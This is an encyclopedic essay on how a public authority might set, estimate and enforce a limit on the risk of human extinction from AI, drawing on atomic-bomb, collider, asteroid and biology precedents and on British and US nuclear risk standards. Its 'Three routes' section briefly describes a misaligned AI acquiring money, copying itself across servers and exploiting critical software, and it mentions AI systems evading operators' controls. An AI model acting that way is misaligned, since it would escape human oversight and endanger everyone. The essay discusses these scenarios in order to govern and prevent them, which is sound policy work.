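# Deliberate governance of extinction risk from AI

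## What it means to manage extinction risk deliberately

Deliberate governance of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which a public authority sets a limit on the probability that AI will kill every human being, measures that probability, acts to keep it within the limit and revises the limit openly. The idea responds to a concern that some prominent researchers hold and others reject. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 25 scientists and scholars in *Science*, warned that unchecked AI development could end in the marginalization or extinction of humanity. If the probability is above zero, its size now depends on many separate decisions, such as how fast a company trains its next model, how much testing it pays for and what a government forbids, and nobody calculates their combined effect.

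### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies from a given cause within a stated period. The period matters because humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is extinction that comes early.

Existential risk is wider than extinction risk. It is the probability of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as irreversible loss of control over its future. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, but the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) restricts it to human extinction.

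Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large but survivable harm, though sources set very different thresholds for how large. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) starts the category at harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

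A policy written for one of these risks may not cover the others. The Californian definition requires a single incident, so it excludes a loss of human influence that builds up over decades, whatever the outcome. A policy against extinction alone would not cover Greaves's example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, because people survive. A policy concerned only with existential risk could miss horrors from which humanity recovers. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as recoverable, but insisted that this did not make them acceptable.

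Extinction is the narrowest of the three targets, and a public authority can define it plainly, by whether anyone is alive. To limit existential risk, officials must first say what humanity's potential consists of, and citizens disagree about that. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that the most popular definitions are techno-utopian, because they count the failure to realise a particular vision of the long-term future as a catastrophe. Philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be. The loss is immense if we sum the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but the answer is less certain if only effects on particular people matter, and a few writers think other species would gain more than humans lost. A government need not settle this before it acts, since the deaths of some eight billion living people are reason enough. The narrow target does not cover permanent tyranny, which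 needs a rule of its own.

### Three routes to extinction

Writers on AI describe three main ways it could lead to extinction. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers train a system with rewards that capture only part of what they want, so the system may learn to follow its instructions literally and miss their purpose. Training data also never cover every situation, so behaviour that looked sound in training may go wrong in a new setting. A capable system with an unwanted goal might then acquire money, copy itself across servers or exploit flaws in software that banks and armies depend on, because such steps help with almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that none of this requires a conscious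 or hostile machine.

An AI system can work as its builders intended and still be misused, for instance by someone who wants to design a new pathogen. Grey and Segerie see the danger in AI removing bottlenecks, so that a single motivated person might manage what once took a team of experts.

Humans could lose influence gradually, with no one party to blame and perhaps no identifiable date when it happened. Companies, governments and militaries hand decisions to AI systems because rivals that avoid the expense of human checking would otherwise outcompete them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more directly lethal version, in which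 AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls risks of this gradual kind "accumulative" and distinguishes them from "decisive" ones. A critic of such scenarios notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

On all three routes, a disaster would have to become much worse before it caused extinction. People live scattered across the planet in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. They therefore divide the path to extinction into steps: a hazard has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and then the means of survival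 or recovery also fail. Evidence that one step would happen is not evidence that the next would follow. Separating the steps is also useful in practice because people can act at each one. Protected food stores, for example, might lower the probability of extinction without making the original accident any less likely.

### Why ordinary regulation falls short

Most safety regulators learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rule. Bostrom argues that people's habits of dealing with danger grew out of similar trial and error with recurring hazards, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. Regulators cannot learn from extinction this way, because nobody would be left to change the rule. Smaller failures can still teach them something about the early steps toward extinction. For example, they can count how often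 AI systems evade their operators' controls, but they cannot use counts to learn how often such an evasion would kill everyone.

Compensation is also inadequate for managing extinction risk. Courts support safety rules by making those who cause harm pay for it, and Bengio and colleagues want to hold developers liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Liability may well prevent many accidents, but a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops increasing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it, which happens far below the scale of extinction. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Developers would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason for care that most polluters lack. That reason is too weak, because a director who weighs only his own life against a large fortune ignores billions of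 other lives.

An accident with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could kill people who never agreed to the risk, including people who never used the product and whose governments had no say in building it. A test pilot, by contrast, accepts risk for pay and can resign. Factory smoke also reaches bystanders, but they can sue, vote for a stricter council or, as a last resort, move away, which no one could do to escape extinction. Bostrom concludes from this that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse a failure to act against a major existential risk.

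### Five tasks and a condition

A society that wants to govern such a risk before the event has five tasks.

1. Set a limit. The authority states a risk threshold, meaning a probability of a specified harm that developers and governments must not exceed. The harm is extinction, and the limit covers all AI systems together over a stated period.
2. Estimate the risk. No record of past extinctions by AI exists, so the figure has to be a judgement on the best available evidence. Bengio and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers, who would submit a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.
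3. Act on the estimate. Governments may license development, restrict what a system may do or halt work on it. Where nobody can measure the probability well, they may use a capability threshold in its place, a stated ability of a model that requires specified safeguards or a halt.
4. Monitor. Auditors, incident reports and checks on large computing centres show whether developers comply and whether the estimate was any good.
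5. Revise the rules. Bengio and colleagues favour requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Such a milestone is a trigger, an observation fixed in advance that obliges someone to act.

A company's directors could choose a sensible limit, hire able analysts, and stop a project when the risk looked too high, all without telling anyone. The people at risk would then depend on the directors' good sense and could not contest their decisions. Deliberate governance therefore also requires that a named body make the decision, publish the limit and the reasons for it, and answer to voters, legislators or courts who can overturn the decision. This public accountability does not guarantee caution, because an electorate may knowingly accept a higher risk than a careful company would.

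This definition is narrower than common usage. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, describes the field as the study and shaping of norms, laws and institutions that help the world "choose the role" of advanced AI. A rule about publishing test results fits that description, but by itself it isn't deliberate governance of extinction risk, because it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

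### Markets, reaction and prohibition

The simplest alternative is to leave the level of risk to developers and their customers. Bostrom gives the standard economic objection that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets probably undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Developers' separate decisions can also add up to a total risk that nobody chose. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each run a one per cent chance per year of causing extinction, and that each considers this tolerable. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent in a year and nearly 40 per cent over ten years, even though every developer stays within its own limit.

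Societies can also wait for disasters and then respond. This is often reasonable for harms that leave survivors, because rules written after an accident address a demonstrated danger, while rules written earlier may burden harmless work. Waiting could even reduce extinction risk if smaller disasters reliably came first and governments responded in time, but that is a large assumption. Bengio and colleagues reject waiting in the case of AI because, they argue, being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

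A ban can be a form of deliberate governance, with the limit on risk set near zero. A legislature would carry out all five tasks if it estimated the probability of extinction, judged even a small probability intolerable, banned the training of systems above a certain capability, searched for secret projects, and specified what evidence would lift the ban. Some risk would remain because existing models would stay in use and other states may refuse to join, so somebody would still have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which governments stand ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections exist.

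A ban adopted as a taboo, without a risk estimate or a procedure for reconsidering it, does not meet the definition of deliberate management, though it might still produce a lower risk than a carefully managed programme. Advocates of prohibition may also reject the label because they think naming any acceptable probability already concedes too much. This is a substantive disagreement about what governments may permit, and describing a ban as "a limit near zero" does not resolve it.

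### A strict state with no limit

A hypothetical state shows what the definition requires. Its government licenses every frontier model, inspects laboratories, requires incident reports within a day, fines offenders heavily and updates its safety standards each year. But officials have never asked what total probability of extinction the country is prepared to accept. Three models pass inspection in the first year, and thirty do five years later. Each is as safe as the original three, but the total risk can still grow because there are more models.

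This state doesn't govern extinction risk deliberately. It acts, monitors and revises, and its inspectors may estimate the danger of each model, but the total risk can grow tenfold without any official breaking a rule or deciding whether it should. The regulator can't reject the thirty-first application on the ground that the country has already reached the level of risk it was willing to accept. Strict standards may contain an implicit limit, but that limit changes with the number of applicants, and citizens can't debate a figure that nobody has worked out.

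This verdict is about how the state makes decisions, not how safe it is. A neighbouring state that openly adopts a five per cent limit on extinction risk and keeps to it meets the definition, even though it may be more dangerous. The strict state could also meet the definition while keeping most of its rules. It would have to choose a limit on total risk, derive the standard for each model from that limit, and tighten the standard as the number of models grows.

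### The position in late 2026

Existing arrangements in the United States, like the strict state, set no limit on extinction risk, and they are much less strict. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an accord on AI safety practices signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The California Legislature requires large developers to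 publish a safety framework but lets them define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The U.S. Code requires an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. These measures provide some estimation and monitoring, but none sets a maximum for the combined probability of extinction from all developers. Outside government, a campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

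## Earlier cases of deliberate decisions about possible extinction

Scientists and governments have faced the possibility of human extinction, or of disasters approaching it, several times before, including with the first atomic bombs, particle colliders, asteroids and hazardous biology. No public authority in these four cases stated beforehand what probability of extinction it would accept, so none of the cases fully meets the definition of deliberate governance. Some meet parts of it. Asteroid astronomers publish their estimates and act when those estimates reach a fixed threshold, and biologists have halted some of their own work before it harmed anyone.

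### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb started many such reactions, their energy might heat the neighbouring air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, described the episode to Horgan in 1991, and Horgan published the account in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

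Emil Konopinski later repeated the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos, and in 1946, a year after the first test, he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported the results. They compared the energy reacting nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose, mostly because its electrons turn heat into radiation that escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. In their summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, they called a chain reaction in air impossible. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that their closing pages left open a "distant probability" of some more complicated way of burning, and that they wanted further work because the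 argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no figure for the risk.

The best-known figure comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When a 1975 article repeated this, Bethe wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected a published claim that he had gambled with humanity's future.

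Both men may be right. The calculations yield no probability, so the number can't have come from them, but Compton could still have named it as the highest probability he would accept. If so, one official had privately set a limit equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of some 2.3 billion in 1945. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, which would have left him poorly placed to apply that limit.

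These accounts mention no one outside the project who took part in the decision. In Germany, the worry reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in memoirs quoted by Inside Science that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Americans heard about the worry after the war, when Time reported that Bethe had assured a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

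The test of July 1945 left the atmosphere intact, and physicists now regard the question as closed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a later calculation that was wrong. The designers of the thermonuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the explosion. The unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues also did not know how readily a nucleus reacts, but they assumed the worst, so a similar error would probably not have overturned their conclusion.

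### Particle colliders and Kent's criticism

In 1999 some members of the public began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks. To destroy the Earth, a strangelet would have to be stable, be able to carry a negative charge, form in the collider and survive slowing down in ordinary matter. It might then absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. Most physicists found the theoretical reasons for thinking that the first three conditions would not be met convincing.

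They also had an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include fast heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like RHIC's produced dangerous strangelets, some should have formed there and destroyed the Moon. Wit Busza and colleagues used this reasoning in a review for Brookhaven. Arnon Dar and colleagues argued from the survival of stars instead, since astronomers would notice if strangelets were destroying stars at a high rate. Both groups derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years. Kent multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then six billion, to get the expected number of deaths each bound would allow.

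| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Average deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A larger risk would conflict with what astronomers observe, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent accepts this, but he objects that both groups at first offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance by themselves. They are sufficient only if the experiment should go ahead even with a risk as high as the bound. He thinks officials would never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Since societies are normally averse to large losses, he argues, they should regard a small chance of killing everyone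 as at least as bad if it would kill 120 people on average. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the subject, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to decide when a small chance of killing everyone is small enough, and neither group had offered one.

Some of the reassurances were also wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound allowed a risk of 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run, so over the 50 million runs in that period it is compatible with the Earth's probable destruction. In their first version, Busza and colleagues said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They had set their bounds at the level where cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime.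 The Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving at that level, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds after Kent criticized them. They relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient, and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understands that the US government had by then authorized the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knows of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. This account comes from Kent, who took part in the dispute, but he quotes both versions.

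To estimate an acceptable limit on the risk of extinction, Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse than killing five, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations lowers it further. If the population stays at ten billion, each person lives a hundred years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction means the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent offers the 10⁻²² figure only as a starting point for discussion.

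Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The main bound from the stars, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, pointing out that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

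One objection to Kent's own limits is that nobody could show that a project meets them, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the safety argument is far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent replies that physicists had hardly tried, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds on the risk considerably. Whatever the limit is, he wants society to agree on it before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and he wants people with no stake in the experiment to help judge whether it complies.

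CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, followed some of this advice with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It published a safety review in 2003 and another in 2008, before the first collisions. The second review addressed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Anything that a cosmic ray creates on Earth flies onward at great speed, but a collider might create something slow enough to stay. The reviewers also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast particles and have still survived. But the reviewers were physicists, several of them from CERN, and no public body had set a limit on acceptable risk for them to apply. Opponents sued without success in the United States and Europe. Both colliders then ran for years without harm, but this is little evidence that the decisions were good, because a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would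 almost always end well too.

### Asteroids

An elected body has been most involved in the case of asteroids. In 1998, under pressure from the US Congress, NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. In 2005 Congress extended the target to those at least 140 metres across, with a deadline of 2020. NASA reached the first goal slightly late and missed the second by a wide margin. The targets specify what share of asteroids astronomers should find, not how much risk the public should bear, but each discovery usually lowers the estimated risk slightly because most asteroids turn out to be on harmless orbits.

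Astronomers have also agreed in advance on how to report a threat. They use the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to show the public how much attention an object deserves, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sends a notification when the chance of an impact passes 1 per cent.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 triggered these arrangements. A telescope network found it on December 27, 2024. *NASA raises the odds that an asteroid could hit the moon* gives its estimated width as 53 to 67 metres, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. According to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026), it crossed the notification threshold in late January. It reached level 3 on the Torino scale. The probability that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent on February 18, 2025, according to AAS Nova's *An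 Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025), but fell close to zero within weeks.

The estimated probability of a collision rose and then fell because observations narrowed down the asteroid's orbit, not because the danger changed. The first observations of an asteroid are compatible with many orbits, which give a long band of possible positions on the date of the encounter. The Earth takes up a small part of that band. New observations shorten the band, so the Earth's share of it grows as long as the Earth remains inside. Once the Earth lies outside the band, the probability falls sharply. An alarming rise can therefore be a normal step towards ruling out a collision.

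After astronomers had dismissed the threat to the Earth, they still gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out that impact too. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid's path had not changed and that astronomers only knew it more precisely. The measurement cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position in the sky from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), it also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years.

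Detecting an asteroid can prevent an impact only if someone can deflect it. NASA tested deflection in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small body that orbits a larger asteroid, and shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. Building such a mission for a particular target takes years. If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been heading for the Moon, experts would have had six years to respond, which Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* calls "extremely short".

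### Research pauses in biology

Biologists have tended to decide by reasoning about mechanisms, without numerical estimates. When they learned in the early 1970s to splice DNA from one organism into another, some of them called for a moratorium until they understood the hazards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume the research under stringent guidelines, which influenced those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The participants, most of them scientists, sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each class to a level of physical and biological containment. The research became routine, and the NIH relaxed many of the rules as scientists gained experience.

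In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It then commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits and held public meetings. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department began to review such proposals individually before funding them. Officials never announced a maximum acceptable probability of a pandemic. The pause and the later reviews applied only to government funding, so laboratories with private or foreign money could continue such experiments.

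The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. The main types of molecule in living things could each take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms use the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). The bacteria might then spread unchecked through a large share of plant and animal species. The group's position, as presented at a National Academies workshop, is that nobody should create mirror bacteria given current understanding, but that work on mirror-image molecules for medicines should continue. Its members expect that countermeasures would probably not prevent widespread harm, and they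 think whole mirror organisms would offer few benefits that the molecules alone could not.

The scientists who warned about mirror life sought wider agreement than the Asilomar scientists had. One of them, the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", and the group planned discussions in Singapore, Paris and Manchester. The response has so far been mostly voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, whereas Britain's main public funder, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and that scientists still disagree about how to handle earlier-stage research.

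Policy analysts differ about the order of the next steps on mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments could prepare the way for governments to act. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for American officials to start on legislation and treaties in parallel, because these take so long. There may be time for either course, since some scientists told the Congressional Research Service that mirror life was more than ten years away and would need heavy investment.

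### What carries over to AI

The asteroid programme looks like the best model, but it is the hardest to copy. Asteroids are natural, so nobody profits from them or lobbies against the search, and their motion is predictable enough that more observations give a better estimate of the probability of impact. The risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, including how they respond to the latest estimate. Still, a public authority could decide in advance what would trigger a response, rehearse that response, and publish each revision of its estimate. It would also have to prepare the public for estimates that rise and fall as evidence improves, since people might otherwise mistake every correction for incompetence.

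Colliders are closer to AI in that any hazard they posed was man-made. But only a few laboratories could build such machines, governments paid for them, and a year's delay would have postponed discoveries without losing anyone market share. Brookhaven could have adopted Kent's procedure on its own. An AI company that waited for an agreed limit would lose customers to rivals that didn't, so the limit would have to bind them all. Kent's complaint about who judges the risk applies more strongly to AI, because a developer's staff and investors stand to gain far more from a favourable assessment than physicists did.

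Scientists on the bomb project feared that Germany would get there first, a kind of rivalry that colliders lacked. The project also faced a well-defined physical question, which a few people could answer by comparing energy gained with energy lost. No comparable calculation exists for an AI system that might pursue unwanted goals in settings its developers never tested.

Biology offers the method that AI companies and regulators can most easily adopt. The Asilomar scientists matched precautions to types of experiment without knowing the probability of disaster, and capability thresholds for AI work in much the same way. Enforcement is harder to copy, because the NIH could withhold grants, whereas most frontier AI is privately funded. Binding developers in rival countries would require something more like arms control. Dangerous and useful work are also harder to separate in AI than in mirror-life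 research. Under the proposed limits on mirror life, biologists could give up the dangerous organism and keep most of the useful chemistry, but a general-purpose model that helps design medicines may also be able to help design a pathogen.

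## Setting a limit on the risk

Regulators of factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors publish limits on the risk of death, unlike the officials behind the atomic bomb and the particle colliders. The regulators' methods are a natural starting point for a limit on extinction risk from AI. But their limits were made for local accidents and may not suit one that could kill eight billion people, and a single limit for the whole world does not specify how much of the risk each developer may create.

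### Individual and societal risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out such limits in detail in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks into three bands. In all but exceptional cases, HSE rules out risks in the top band, whatever their benefits. It regards risks in the bottom band as broadly acceptable and usually asks for little further action to reduce them. People tolerate risks in the middle band in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as the risks are properly assessed, periodically reviewed and kept as low as reasonably practicable.

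HSE sets the boundaries by individual risk, the chance that a given person will die from the hazard in a year. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group. HSE offers these figures as guidelines and says that the upper ones "rarely bite". British construction workers, for example, died at a rate of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000.

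Individual risk does not depend on how many people share the danger. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. On average, it kills one of them a century. If 100,000 people live nearby at the same individual risk, the average is ten deaths a year, which could mean one explosion a century that kills 1,000 people.

Regulators therefore also measure societal risk, which relates the frequency of accidents to the number of people they kill. They plot it as a frequency–number curve, with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the number of accidents per year that analysts expect to kill at least N people on the vertical axis. The curve falls from left to right, since every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require a plant's curve to stay below it.

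HSE has fixed one point on such a limit. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This general criterion is based on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

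### Safety goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to its figures by a different route. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), American regulators licensed reactors for years without saying in numbers how safe was safe enough, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission's advisory committee urged it to consider numerical goals. In 1986 it settled on two:

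- An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

For example, if other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first goal would allow 1 in 2 million. Both goals limit the risk to individuals. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer goal, which refers to a population, does not depend on how many people the plant affects. A plant beside a city and a plant beside a village could therefore meet it equally well.

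Inspections can't show how many cancers a reactor will cause, so the NRC also uses an engineering benchmark: the chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. Under a separate guideline, the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million per year of operation. The commission uses its goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1990 it told its staff not to turn the numerical objectives into licensing requirements, because the estimates were still too uncertain.

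### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit does not determine what to do about risk below it. British law requires employers to reduce risk further wherever this is reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, the operator of a chemical site must explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so. The operator may reject a sensible precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the closer the risk is to the upper limit, the greater the disproportion must be.

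American nuclear companies have worked under a similar rule for about 50 years, but in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop it and rely on fixed dose limits. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared the rule to telling drivers to obey a 55-mile-per-hour limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objected in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that people would receive more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money." The two men do not disagree about the science, since the NRC kept its model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and declined to name a dose below which radiation is harmless, according to Mondaq's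 *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The change could take effect early in 2027.

A legislature that limits extinction risk would face the same choice. A limit alone would let a developer use up its whole allowance even when it could halve the risk cheaply. If the developer only had a duty to take practicable precautions, it could go ahead with a very dangerous system once it had taken all the precautions it could afford. HSE's combination of a limit and a duty avoids both results. Nieh's complaint is still partly right, because a developer with such a duty never quite knows when it has done enough, but that seems a minor drawback when the harm is extinction.

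### From fifty deaths to eight billion

To extend HSE's societal criterion beyond 50 deaths, we need a rule for how the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. The simplest is inverse proportion, so that an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. HSE made this assumption itself in its guidance for chemical sites. The permitted yearly frequency F of an accident that kills N or more people is then

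F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

For extinction, N is about 8 billion, which gives a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or 1 in 800 billion.

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, each person's yearly chance of dying this way would also be 1 in 10,000, because extinction kills everyone. That just meets HSE's individual limit for the public, but it is 80 million times the extended societal limit. The table shows what each standard would allow if a government applied it to extinction. The last row uses a 1980 proposal by the NRC's advisory committee to give large accidents extra weight, with a coefficient of 1.2, applied here as an exponent on the number of deaths.

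| Standard applied to extinction | Highest yearly probability | Average deaths a year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Broadly acceptable individual risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Societal limit, inverse proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Societal limit, extra weight for large accidents | about 1 in 35 trillion | 0.0002 |

There are good reasons to distrust the last two rows. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold even for a burst dam. Extinction would involve 160 million times as many deaths as the case that ministers considered. The criterion also covers a single site, and Britain tolerates many of them, whereas a limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI systems together. Nor did HSE enforce the societal criterion by itself. Where the individual risks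 from a chemical site were acceptable, its policy was to seek only voluntary improvements. The last two rows may also be too lenient, because inverse proportion treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths and leaves out everyone who might have lived later. This is one reason why Kent's proposed limits are stricter still.

So 1 in 800 billion is not a credible limit on extinction risk. Even if it were, no developer could show that it met the limit, and a government that adopted it would in effect be banning the technology. But if we loosen the limit by a factor of a million to allow for all these objections, it becomes 1 in 800,000, which is still 80 times stricter than 1 in 10,000. Anyone who defends 1 in 10,000 by pointing out that people accept such risks at work or near a factory is relying on a standard designed for dangers that threaten a few people at a time.

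### Accumulated risk and risk budgets

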